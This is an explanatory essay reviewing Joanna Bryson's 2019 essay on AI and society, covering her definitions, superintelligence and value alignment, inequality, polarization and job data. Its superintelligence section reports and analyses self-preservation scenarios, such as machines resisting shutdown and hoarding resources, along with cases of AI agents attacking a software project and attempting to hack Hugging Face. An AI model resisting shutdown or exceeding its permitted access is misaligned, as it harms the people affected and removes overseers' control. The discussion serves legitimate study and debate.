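# Joanna Bryson's essay "The Past Decade and Future of AI's Impact on Society" (2019)

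## The essay, its origins and its definitions

Joanna Bryson's *The Past Decade and Future of AI's Impact on Society* (2019) is an essay of about thirty pages on how artificial intelligence (AI) and digital networks have affected work, inequality, privacy and politics, and how governments should respond. Bryson, a computer scientist, wrote it for a book that the Spanish bank BBVA gives away to general readers. Her decade starts around 2007 with the smartphone, because once a large part of society carried a connected device everywhere, the people who build AI had an enormous record of human knowledge and behaviour to train it on.

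Bryson mainly argues that AI is a less unusual technology than people expected. She thinks most people overlooked the AI already in use around them because they were waiting for a machine in human form. In the 1980s companies were using rule-based "expert systems" to check circuit boards and catch credit card fraud. Engineers had long used neural networks to run industrial controls, and the statistical methods of the 1990s made web search possible. If AI is ordinary in this sense, its problems should mostly be familiar too, though perhaps more urgent. Much of that conclusion depends on how Bryson defines her terms.

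### Bryson and the making of the essay

Bryson's curriculum vitae (2025) lists a first degree in behavioral science from Chicago, further degrees in AI and in psychology from Edinburgh, and a doctorate in computer science from MIT, with a dissertation on engineering complex agents from modular parts. She then spent a year in a Harvard laboratory modelling how primates learn. She had also programmed for trading firms in Chicago and consulted for LEGO on the robot kit that became Mindstorms. From 2002 to January 2020 she taught at the University of Bath in England, where she was a Reader (about equal to a tenured associate professor) when she wrote the essay. Since February 2020 she has been Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin.

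The essay began as a 30-page white paper on the current and potential impacts of AI, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, commissioned from Bryson. She delivered an early version in May 2017 and then extended it; the preprint is dated 26 October 2018. The finished chapter appeared in 2019 in *Towards a New Enlightenment? A Transcendent Decade*. BBVA OpenMind's introduction to the volume, *Towards a New Enlightenment?* (2019), describes it as a look back over the most important changes of the previous ten years. According to BBVA's news item on the launch, *Carlos Torres Vila* (2019), which is named after the bank's chairman, the book was the eleventh in its series and had more than 20 authors. Perset, Nishigata and Aranda also thank Bryson as a contributor to the OECD's 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence in Society*.

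The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* cites the essay as an early survey, listing it among seven works that began to address AI's societal impact. The University of Bath's research portal records 3,817 downloads of the essay.

### The definitions

Bryson admits that not everyone uses her definitions. She took them partly from a 1984 AI textbook by Patrick Winston, whose course she had helped teach at MIT, and partly from the study of animal behaviour, where the idea goes back to the Victorian biologist George Romanes.

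Bryson defines intelligence as the capacity to do the right thing at the right time, when doing nothing would be worse. To do this, a system must be able to perceive a context, act, and connect the context with the action. A thermostat meets this definition because it detects that the room has cooled below a set temperature, can switch the heating on, and has a mechanism that links the two. A plant that responds to the direction of light also meets it.

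Most people wouldn't call a thermostat intelligent, and Bryson's term *cognitive* is closer to ordinary usage. A system is cognitive if it can modify its own intelligence by learning new contexts, new actions or new connections between them. A mechanical thermostat can't do that, and Bryson says a plant can't either.

Bryson treats intelligence as the kind of computation that turns a context into an action. She defines computation as any transformation of information, and holds that it is a physical process that takes time, space and energy, not a branch of mathematics. Running two computations at once may double the speed if the task divides perfectly, but she says it also doubles the space and energy needed. Strictly, it doubles the power, but the total energy need not increase, because each machine runs for half the time. In *Anthropomorphising AI Is an Impediment to a Stable Society*,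 a talk from her years at Bath, she starts from the same contrast with mathematics and adds that humans came to dominate the planet's ecosystem by learning to share the results of their computation.

Bryson uses this point to argue against the hope of living forever as software. A digital mind would still need physical storage, no storage is permanent, and digital formats last at most five years on average. The five-year figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, since people routinely copy data from old formats to new ones. But someone has to keep copying the data and paying for the machines, so a mind would not be immortal simply by being digital.

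By convention, AI means artifacts (things people deliberately make), usually digital, that extend any of the capacities of natural intelligence. This includes speech recognition, machine vision, and fixed rule systems that never learn. Bryson considers counting every artifact that extends human powers to perceive and act, which would presumably include telescopes and cranes. She concedes that this would be an odd use of the word, but it would let her compare AI with a much longer history of technology. A few months later, she added human action to the definition in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a draft chapter for lawyers and regulators. There she describes AI as often meaning artifacts that detect contexts for human actions, and only sometimes machines that act themselves (Bryson, 2019).

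Bryson defines machine learning as any way of programming AI that combines ordinary hand coding with automated generalization from data through accumulated statistics. She stresses the hand coding because somebody has to connect a source of data to an internal representation of it before a system can learn anything.

Bryson defines robots as artifacts that sense and act in the physical world in real time, which makes a smartphone a robot. It has microphones and sensors that register when it is turning or falling, and it acts by intervening with its user and sending instructions to other devices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead defines robots as physical machines that move and exert force, for example through a gripper or a wheel. A typical factory robot, which follows a complete script with hardly any sensory input, is a clear case of a robot under the encyclopedia's definition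 and a marginal one under Bryson's. A smartphone is a clear case under Bryson's definition and a marginal one under the encyclopedia's. Her definition suits an essay about surveillance because it puts a listening device in the kitchen in the same class as a drone.

Autonomy is the capacity to act as an individual, and it always comes in degrees. A country loses its autonomy if its institutions collapse and only the separate actions of its citizens have any effect, or if outside powers gain so much influence that its own government no longer affects what it does. People are never wholly autonomous. Families, employers and governments shape what they do, and even their own cells may turn cancerous and harm the rest of the body. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it can sense the world and select an action to fit its present situation. Bryson accepts this usage but adds that designers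 and operators together still determine the machine's actions. The designers decide what information it can get and what it can do, and the operators decide whether, when and where it runs.

Bryson's broad definition of intelligence is useful chiefly because it separates "intelligent" from "humanlike". If a thermostat has intelligence, then intelligence alone can't produce ambition or a wish for status, and anyone who expects those traits in a machine has to explain where they would come from. The definition also lets her ask the same questions of animals, machines and human organizations.

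Bryson's definition separates things that have intelligence from things that don't, and the further test of being cognitive separates learners from non-learners, but neither gives a way to measure how much more capable one learner is than another. Much of the public worry about AI is about that difference. The definition also depends on what counts as the "right" thing to do. For a thermostat, that is whatever suits the person who set it, and for a plant it is presumably whatever helps it survive and reproduce. Bryson doesn't say whose standard applies to a system that serves one party at another's expense, as an advertising system might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a stricter definition of intelligent behaviour, as complex behaviour conducive to reaching goals. That would probably exclude the thermostat because its behaviour isn't complex enough. It also mentions goals explicitly,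 though it doesn't specify whose goals they are.

### AI as a designed artifact

The essay rests on the premise that AI is an artifact. Bryson argues that discovering an algorithm does not create a machine; people have to build one. Every intelligent system they build has an *architecture*, a layout through which energy and information flow, nearly always with places where some information stays (its memory). The architecture determines what the system can perceive, remember and do, and in her view whoever chose it is responsible for it.

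Bryson rejects two arguments against holding designers responsible for what their systems do. One is that a designer can disclaim the actions of a system that contains a random-number generator, but including the generator was itself a deliberate choice. The other is that parents also create intelligent beings, yet don't answer for their grown children's actions. Bryson replies in a footnote that childbirth is a different kind of creation. Parents may shape some of a child's upbringing, but they can't choose the basic social dispositions that humans share with other primates, whereas designers can choose a machine's dispositions.

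Bryson holds that engineers should establish a system's safety and validity while they design its architecture, which is the work known as systems engineering. The discipline is older than the computer, and universities have always taught it as a main part of computer science. She therefore states flatly that "AI safety is not a new field", and is irritated with people who claim otherwise.

Bryson is right that engineers were building AI into dependable products long before anyone spoke of AI safety. However, her premise that AI is an artifact is weaker when applied to machine learning. Whoever trains a system chooses the data, the representation and the learning method, but not each thing the system then learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a machine-learning system is typically opaque even to experts, who may not know what pattern it has picked up. In 2017, for example,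 Bryson, Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan reported in *Science* that a program which learns the meanings of words from ordinary text also picks up humanlike biases that nobody wrote into it. Bryson can fairly answer that somebody chose the text, and that may be enough for assigning blame. But her premise is much more useful for deciding who must answer for a system than for predicting what the system will do, and people who call AI safety a new field are mostly concerned with prediction.

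The premise is much older than the essay. According to SCAI's *Professor Joanna J Bryson*, a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, her first publication on ethics was "Just Another Artifact" in 1998, and she had a part in the "Principles of Robotics" that a British group drew up in 2010. That same year she published a chapter with the deliberately blunt title "Robots Should Be Slaves".

### The plan of the essay

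After the definitions Bryson takes up the concerns that people have raised about AI, in four groups:

- artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, including the fear that AI will outcompete humanity;
- inequality and employment;
- privacy, personal liberty and autonomy;
- the autonomy, revenue and liability of corporations, which she says people seldom discuss.

Bryson groups concerns about AI by the kind of policy each would call for, as one might expect in a paper that started at the OECD. She aims to say whether each is not a real problem, a problem of technology in general, or a problem specific to AI. By technology in general she mostly means information and communication technology (ICT), the wider category that includes phones, networks and databases. She then proposes remedies in three areas: employment and social stability, privacy and innovation, and responsibility for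 AI. She calls her recommendations "expert though unproven".

Bryson considers the effects of AI good on the whole. With a phone, a farmer in a poor country can check crop prices and the weather forecast, and she credits such access with helping to reduce extreme poverty. A traveller can find the way through a city without knowing the language. She leaves military uses out of the essay because, she says, other scholars already cover them and governments regulate them by different means. The Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026) reports on her later chapter in a NATO series, which examines how the US military and the European Union regulate AI and concludes that humans must make and safeguard the rules.

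Bryson considers almost nothing in the four groups unique to AI. She sees superintelligence as a problem that human societies already have, and she blames no single technology for inequality. She does see something new in privacy, but she attributes it to ICT as a whole. These conclusions rest partly on her evidence and partly on her definitions. If thermostats, plants and people all have intelligence, and AI is any artifact that extends it, little could be unique to AI.

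## Why Bryson says superintelligence is not a danger special to AI

Bryson starts with the concerns she calls most sensational, that AI will surpass human abilities, take control of resources and outcompete humanity until people die out. She concludes that superintelligence is a real problem, but that human cultures already face it and AI adds to it. In the essay, superintelligence means that a system has learned how to learn, so its abilities grow at an increasing pace. The worries are that ordinary people may soon be unable to understand such a system and that it may develop subgoals its designers never intended. She cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom on subgoals, and his paper contains the main argument she has to answer.

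### Bostrom's case

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a very intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of calculating digits of pi or making paperclips. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system couldn't hold a very complex goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that these combinations are possible, not that engineers could easily install any goal they liked.

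The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so very different agents would probably share them. An agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to keep existing so that it can continue working towards that goal. It also has reasons to protect the goal from changes, improve its own reasoning, and gather matter and energy. Even a modest goal may not limit how much it gathers. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep recounting them, as long as each recount slightly raised its chance of success without sacrificing anything else it cared about.

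Bostrom qualifies this too. Software that can copy itself may not need to preserve any particular copy, and an agent with poor technology or equally strong rivals may lose more than it gains by expanding. But he warns against trusting a machine just because it has cooperated so far. A machine that cooperates only to serve its goal will stop when harming people would serve that goal better, even if it has no hatred or ambition.

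### General intelligence and the limits of search

Bryson first replies that people use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) both for AI that could learn anything without limit and for humanlike AI. She calls merging the two incoherent, because human intelligence has significant limits. She considers both to be myths, because no intelligence can solve every problem and even extremely powerful AI is unlikely to be much like a human.

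She is right that the two meanings differ, but many people who warn about AGI mean neither. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper that criticises ranking minds on a single scale, describes the common usage, in which AGI has roughly human-level ability across a wide range of domains and superintelligence exceeds people in practically all of them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also refer to "human-level" general intelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper. A system could reach that level without solving every problem or resembling a person, so Bryson's rejection of those two myths doesn't rule it out.

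Bryson uses combinatorics, the mathematics of counting possible arrangements, to argue that no intelligence can solve everything. An agent with 100 possible actions has 100 × 100 = 10,000 two-step plans. Each further step multiplies the number by 100, so there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ ten-step plans. A computer that checked a billion plans every second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. People have far more than 100 possible actions and perform far more than ten in a day, so neither a brain nor a machine can plan by checking every possibility.

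The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't imply a ceiling near human ability. Chess also has far too many possible games for any computer to search them all, yet computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. Success depends on how well a searcher picks out the few plans worth examining, and Bryson grants that some methods do this better than others for a given purpose. She also explains that humans got so far ahead of other species because many people search at once, each on part of a problem, and share what they find through language. This seems to favour machines, because copies of an AI system can also divide up a problem and share results, perhaps faster than people can, though each copy needs its own hardware.

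Bryson writes that much of AI's recent growth came from using machine learning to mine what humanity had already discovered. She expected this strategy to "soon plateau", at which point artificial and human intelligence would share the same, still expanding boundary of knowledge.

By 2026, AI was itself moving that boundary, at least in mathematics. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who writes an AI research newsletter, reports that an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. The system completed a proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified it, and the system then improved the result twice.

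One can read the forecast narrowly, as saying that progress from mining human knowledge would level off without new search. The proof is consistent with that reading, because the system found something that no human text contained. But anyone who relied on the essay in 2019 would have expected AI to slow down near the limits of human knowledge, and in mathematics it did not. Mathematics is unusually favourable, though. Bryson notes that searching in parallel helps only if the searchers can recognise a solution when one of them finds it. Lean can check proofs, but nothing comparable checks a foreign policy or a business plan, so progress there may be slower.

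### Motives and architecture

Bryson also argues that intelligence alone wouldn't make a machine want to dominate anyone. She attributes people's desire for acceptance by a group, recognition within it and power over outsiders to their particular evolutionary history as social apes, and she adds that these desires vary even from person to person. Machines that already beat people at chess, arithmetic and lip-reading, she says, have shown no ambition.

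Bostrom agrees with most of this. He opens his paper by warning against reading human motives into machines, using an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Covers of old science-fiction magazines showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if an alien would be attracted to human women. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research plan that Bryson also cites, see no reason to expect a "lust for power" in machines either. They fear that machines might take resources people are using, because more resources help with nearly any goal. Bryson's point about evolution is a good reply to the popular image of rebellious machines, but it doesn't weaken Bostrom's argument.

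Bryson also holds that machines will learn humanlike social behaviour only if somebody designs them for it. That has become harder to defend because companies now train language models on human writing, which includes plenty of bargaining, threats and scheming. Her 2017 study with Caliskan and Narayanan showed that a program can pick up human biases from ordinary text, so it might pick up competitive habits too.

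Bryson's point about architecture is a better reply to Bostrom. She describes a chess robot that learns to shoot the people who switch it off at night, and a filing robot that turns the planet into paperclips. She finds both ludicrous, because no one has made a chess program that represents any resource beyond the board (except perhaps time) or that can fire a gun. A snake can't play the flute, however intelligent it is. She cites Bostrom's paper here, but only the paperclips appear in it. The chess robot that resists being turned off comes from earlier work by Stephen Omohundro.

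Bryson is plainly right about chess programs. A machine can't protect itself unless it has some representation of its off switch and some way to affect the people who use the switch. But designers can misjudge what a system can reach. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set out to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. The resulting design included a makeshift radio that nobody had intended, which used the tracks on the circuit board to pick up signals from nearby computers and amplified them.

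General AI agents have far wider reach than either system because they can run programs, browse the web and send messages. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model with internet access attacked a real software project. One reading is that Bostrom feared this kind of thing, since the model took harmful steps that nobody had planned. On Bryson's reading, people chose to connect the model to the internet and switch off some of its safeguards, so they made the incident possible and should answer for it. Both can be true, but Bryson's reading, like her artifact premise generally, doesn't help engineers predict such behavior.

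AIhub (2026) asked a panel of researchers about a similar case, in which an OpenAI model attempted to hack Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University accepted the phrase "rogue AI" in some sense, but compared the case to ordinary programs that damage a file system before anyone can stop them. His comparison supports Bryson's view that the problem is an old one, though he also concedes that people can lose control of software they made.

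### Culture and corporations as superintelligence

Bryson accepts the idea behind superintelligence, that systems that learn to learn can grow exponentially. She says futurists are wrong only in placing this in the future, because she thinks it describes human culture over the last 10,000 years, since the invention of writing. (Writing is closer to 5,000 years old, and 10,000 years fits farming better.) People used tools and records to invent better tools and records. Nobody designed the resulting system as a whole, and it has warmed the climate and reduced the number of species without anyone intending it to.

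Bryson extends the point to organisations. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a corporation or a government can be an agent in its own right, and she likens this to calling such bodies AI. Corporations sometimes seek to dominate, which she attributes to the people in them and to the undisciplined, evolutionary way they gain size and power. If organisations can already be superintelligent in this sense, governments have a reason to regulate them now, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligent machine.

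This is a good argument for governing corporations, but it is little reason to worry less about machines. If one system that learns to learn has already done enormous damage that nobody intended, Bostrom could reasonably cite that as evidence for his view.

The claim about exponential growth also requires a measure of intelligence because, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out, intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it lies on a single scale. The two works Bryson cites for the growth of human culture are about how much of the planet's plant growth people take and how the total mass of large animals has changed. Those are measures of human impact, not intelligence. Futurists who predict an intelligence explosion have the same problem.

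Corporations also face a restraint that a machine might not, because they act through people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or worry about prison. Bryson herself argues later in the essay that justice works by threatening people with isolation and loss of power or standing, and that no one can apply such threats to machines that people design. A corporation that replaced most of its staff with AI would therefore lose some of the restraint she relies on, which makes AI at least a special version of the old problem.

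In her last argument, Bryson sees no reason to expect human extinction even if AGI were possible and AI competed with people by natural selection, because humans haven't wiped out the many species they directly depend on, especially microbes.

The comparison with gut bacteria is reassuring only while AI depends on people. Humans have wiped out many species they didn't depend on, and Bryson treats the loss of biodiversity as one of the gravest results of human progress. At present AI systems need people to make chips, run power stations and repair data centres. While that lasts, even a machine with Bostrom's kind of goal would have a reason to keep people alive. The comparison gives no reason to expect that people would be safe afterwards. Even while AI needs people, they might not stay in charge, since humans depend on their gut bacteria without giving them a say in decisions.

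### The objection to value alignment

Many AI researchers hope to address Bostrom's concern through value alignment, which means making AI pursue what people want or value. Bryson considers its popularity a worrying trend. She takes value alignment to mean that society should lead and approve the direction of science and technology. She says this may sound democratic but is better seen as populist.

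Bryson argues that a society uses science to perceive its situation and governance to choose what to do. Public feeling can't settle what is true about nature, and a society that looked only at what it wanted to know would blind itself. She compares asking the public what it wants from AI to asking which science-fiction film it wants to come true. People might choose something impossible or something they would hate to live in. She says good policy nearly always comes from informed negotiation among a limited number of experts, and that the negotiators should be human because the public can hold humans to account.

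She cites Soares and Fallenstein for the idea, but their proposal is quite different. They want to build an agent that learns its operators' preferences and acts on them. They imagine a superintelligent system that sets out to cure cancer and kidnaps people as test subjects. Its operators wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but nobody can write out everything that phrase covers. Teaching by example is also hard, because if trainers label scenes of happy people as good, the system may learn to value mechanical dolls that imitate happiness. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want a system that detects ambiguities in its examples and asks its operators about them.

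They add that a machine could understand its operators' intentions perfectly and still not pursue them. People know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway.

None of this involves a public vote on research, so Bryson is attacking a different proposal with the same name. Her objection is still relevant to whose preferences should count, a question Soares and Fallenstein mostly leave to philosophers. They mention operators, all humans and all sapient creatures as candidates, and they warn that a few operators in total control of a superintelligent system would hold unprecedented power. Bryson's accountable negotiators are one possible answer, but they would still need a machine that does what they decide, which is the problem Soares and Fallenstein set out to solve.

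### Bryson's view in 2026 and the wider debate

Bryson still holds this position. In her conference slides *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson (2026) writes that the intelligence explosion "is us", meaning humans helped by AI, and she now counts 12,000 years of AI. She puts the words "We're the Paperclips" next to a chart of how people convert other life and fossil fuels into more biomass but fewer species.

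The same slides break a chatbot companion into a model derived from human culture, the guardrails that its makers add, and a memory of the user. She calls the result "By no means autonomous", which is hard to reconcile with another of her slides, which calls autonomy a continuum. The phrase fairly describes a chatbot that only answers questions, but it is much less accurate for an agent that works for hours on a connected computer. *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty*, Max Planck Law's announcement of a talk she gave in September 2026, similarly says that AI systems express capital and existing human culture, "not personality".

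She is also confident that people can keep control of AI. In a 2019 chapter, Bryson and Theodorou say the legal and technical problems of keeping control are fairly well understood, and the real difficulty is finding the political will to hold people accountable. In *Posts in 2026*, Bryson (2026) comments on her recent papers and calls it a myth that AI is necessarily opaque, since people design it and can require it to be transparent. But in an undated comment for the University of Bath, she grants that engineers sometimes make mistakes and that no one can guarantee otherwise.

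Her closest allies are probably the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, her co-author on the 2017 bias study, and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They care less about how intelligent a system is than about how much power people give it. Bryson agrees with them about human control, but her argument doesn't depend on change being slow. She writes that AI is already changing society faster than people realise.

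Many people who work on AI are far more worried than Bryson. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Tom Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview. Irving believes the AI companies' alignment plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they would keep working once AI surpasses human level. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of the major Western AI companies have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

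Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, has warned that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could threaten humanity with extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). But he also told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because his research pointed to a technical solution. These researchers may be wrong about the dates, but Irving doubts something that Bryson and Theodorou treated as fairly well understood in 2019, and Bengio is still researching it.

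Bryson's emphasis on accountability doesn't depend on her being right about that. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *Expert Comment* that when AI companies warn of existential risks (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) from their own technology, the public that funds it should demand more than promises of economic growth.

Critics of such warnings often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Bryson doesn't quite say this, though she moves on from superintelligence to what she calls more substantial concerns. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its present harms or its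 benefits, and a control group read none.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured this. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. However, all three measured only what individuals said after reading a few headlines. If talk of catastrophe distracts parliaments, newsrooms or funding bodies from present harms, experiments like these wouldn't detect it.

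Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They report that warnings of extinction from AI haven't produced lasting public pressure, and that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

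## How AI affects work, inequality, privacy and elections

Bryson counts work and inequality among the more substantial concerns about AI. People have worried for centuries that machines would replace workers, but she thinks most of the disruption turned out for the better, since people now live longer and fewer infants die. She worries mainly about politics, because she thinks technology can concentrate wealth, and in rich countries high inequality has coincided with political polarization, which she defines as the inability of parties to cooperate in government. She also describes a separate process in which searchable personal records let others predict and influence what people do, and both processes affect elections.

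### How lower costs can concentrate wealth

Bryson was still researching the first step with the political scientist Nolan McCarty when she wrote the essay. When transport is expensive, people buy from a nearby supplier even if a better one exists far away, so many suppliers stay in business. Small suppliers are also protected when customers don't know about the alternatives or when firms are hard to expand. A technology that removes these barriers lets customers everywhere choose the same few suppliers, who then take business from the rest. Bryson's examples from the late 1800s include oil, railways, the telegraph and better shipping.

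Bryson adds that firms that get all the business will also get all the wealth. This goes too far, because customers keep part of the gain through lower prices or better products. Cheap communication also helps small specialists find buyers abroad, so it doesn't always favour large firms. Her argument is strongest where size improves the product, as with a search engine that learns from its users.

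Bryson thinks digital services also hide some of the wealth. Customers now do unpaid work for companies when they scan their own groceries or fill in an airline's forms, presumably in return for lower prices. Users of "free" web services give their data and attention in exchange. Nobody puts a price on each exchange, so it doesn't appear in measured income, and governments that tax income or turnover miss it. She suggests that this may help explain why productivity seems to have stood still, and why inequality has grown, since governments can't redistribute what they don't record. But the companies' advertising revenue does appear in their accounts, so the unrecorded part is mostly the value that users give and receive, along with data that companies store for later use. She proposes a tax on wealth to address the problem.

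Bryson writes that inequality and polarization in rich countries were last this high just before and after the First World War. Both were low from 1945 to about 1978, when tax rates were around 50%, governments built welfare states and wages kept pace with productivity. Then wages levelled off, and inequality and polarization began to rise. She thinks the change was so sharp that it looks more like the result of policy than of technology. She speculates that influential people saw the Cold War ending and stopped supporting policies meant to prevent communist uprisings. But 1978 seems early for that, since the Berlin Wall stood until 1989.

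Bryson also argues that no single technology can be especially to blame, because the late 1800s saw similar trends. This rules out AI as a unique cause, but not technology in general, since her own examples are railways and the telegraph. It may be that technology concentrates income and policy determines how much of it governments redistribute. She accepts that information and communication technology (ICT) may be the main technology now adding to inequality. In a footnote to the preprint, she notes that global inequality is falling, partly thanks to ICT, so her argument concerns inequality within rich countries.

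### How hardship can lead to polarization

Inequality and polarization rise and fall together, but Bryson says either can change first and nobody fully understands why. In *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline* (2018; final version 2020), Stewart, McCarty and Bryson use a mathematical model to show how hardship could cause polarization. They wanted to reconcile two rival explanations of populist voting: economic anxiety and hostility between social groups.

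In the model, each person repeatedly chooses whether to deal with someone from their own group or with an outsider. Deals with outsiders yield more when they succeed, because outsiders bring different knowledge, but they fail more often, because people find it harder to coordinate with those they know less well. In the main simulations, a deal inside the group always succeeds and yields 0.5, while a deal with an outsider yields 1 but succeeds only 60% of the time. Dealing with outsiders is therefore better on average, yielding 0.6 compared with 0.5.

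The model also has something like a poverty line, below which a person's welfare drops steeply. In a simplified example with the same numbers, someone who makes five deals inside the group gets exactly 2.5, while someone who makes five with outsiders gets 3 on average. In a rich economy where nobody risks going broke, dealing with outsiders is the better choice. If the economy declines until anyone who gets less than 2.5 goes broke, deals inside the group are still safe, but five deals with outsiders bring in 2 or less about 32% of the time. A cautious person therefore deals inside the group, despite the lower average.

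If conditions get so bad that people need 4 to survive, deals inside the group never provide enough, but deals with outsiders do about 34% of the time. Taking the risk of dealing with outsiders then becomes the best choice again. Stewart and colleagues call this "gambling for redemption".

People in the model tend to copy others who are doing better, so successful habits spread. In a second version, a deal with an outsider also requires the outsider to be willing. If the outsider chooses their own group with probability *p*, the chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − *p*). Once everyone keeps to their own group, *p* is 1 and the chance is zero. A person who approaches outsiders when no one else does then gains nothing, even after the economy recovers, although everyone would be better off if they all did it. A decline can therefore push people into polarization that a recovery doesn't reverse.

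Rising inequality also makes people avoid dealing with outsiders, even in an economy that is healthy on average. Stewart and colleagues simulated a population in which the richest tenth gained while the rest lost. The poorer majority began to avoid outsiders, and the habit then spread to everyone. Reducing inequality afterwards didn't undo it. The researchers suggest that a shared crisis, such as a war, could give people a reason to cooperate again, and that governments could keep people far enough from poverty to make dealing with outsiders worth the risk.

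The model shows that this mechanism is possible, assuming that people's own group is the safer choice. It includes no technology or political parties, so it does not support the earlier claim that AI or ICT causes inequality. The history only partly fits the model. Polarization fell by the end of the Second World War, which is consistent with a shared crisis being able to reverse it. But Bryson says the financial crisis between the wars was enough to reduce polarization in the United States and Britain, whereas in the model an economic decline usually makes it worse. Only the model's exception for extreme hardship could explain that difference.

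Stewart and colleagues also compared US states across the presidential elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016. They measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other one. The gap was larger in states with more unequal incomes (t = 5.2, p < 0.01), and the result held when they controlled for demographic factors. This fits the model, but it can't show whether the inequality or the gap in feelings came first. They expect each to cause the other, because people who avoid outsiders miss profitable deals, which weakens the economy further. Another limitation is that they measured voters' feelings rather than parties' failure to cooperate.

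Bryson also hypothesizes that as group identity becomes more important, people may state beliefs to show which side they are on and care less about whether those beliefs are true. She thinks this could help disinformation spread and weaken trust in experts.

### Jobs since 2022

Bryson expected that if governments reduced inequality, they would also reduce employment problems, however fast technology changed, because when money circulates in a community, people find ways to employ each other, for example in teaching, journalism, food, music or home decoration. She also warned against reading too much into job cuts, because companies retrain experienced staff in good times and use bad times as an excuse to lay people off.

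*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on what has happened since generative AI became common. The researchers used records from ADP, an American payroll company, for a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and compared employment at different ages.

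They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

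Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Their sample also overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs. But the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later, long after interest rates had peaked, so expensive borrowing is unlikely to fully explain it.

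French evidence points the same way. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compares both occupations and firms. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment, so the change isn't visible in the number of employees alone.

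Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a larger but less certain figure from two American organisations, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. Their researchers projected white-collar job growth forward from its 2005 to 2019 trend and found about 31.9 million jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million the trend implied. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers were never hired, but caution that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap. The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI, which nobody can check.

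None of these studies tests Bryson's expectation, because none compares places that reduced inequality with places that didn't. But they do show that it leaves out the people most affected so far, young people who haven't been hired at all. Bryson had in mind employees who lose some work and retrain while keeping most of their income. An employer can't retain or retrain people it never hired, and without a first job they may never gain the experience that seems to protect older workers.

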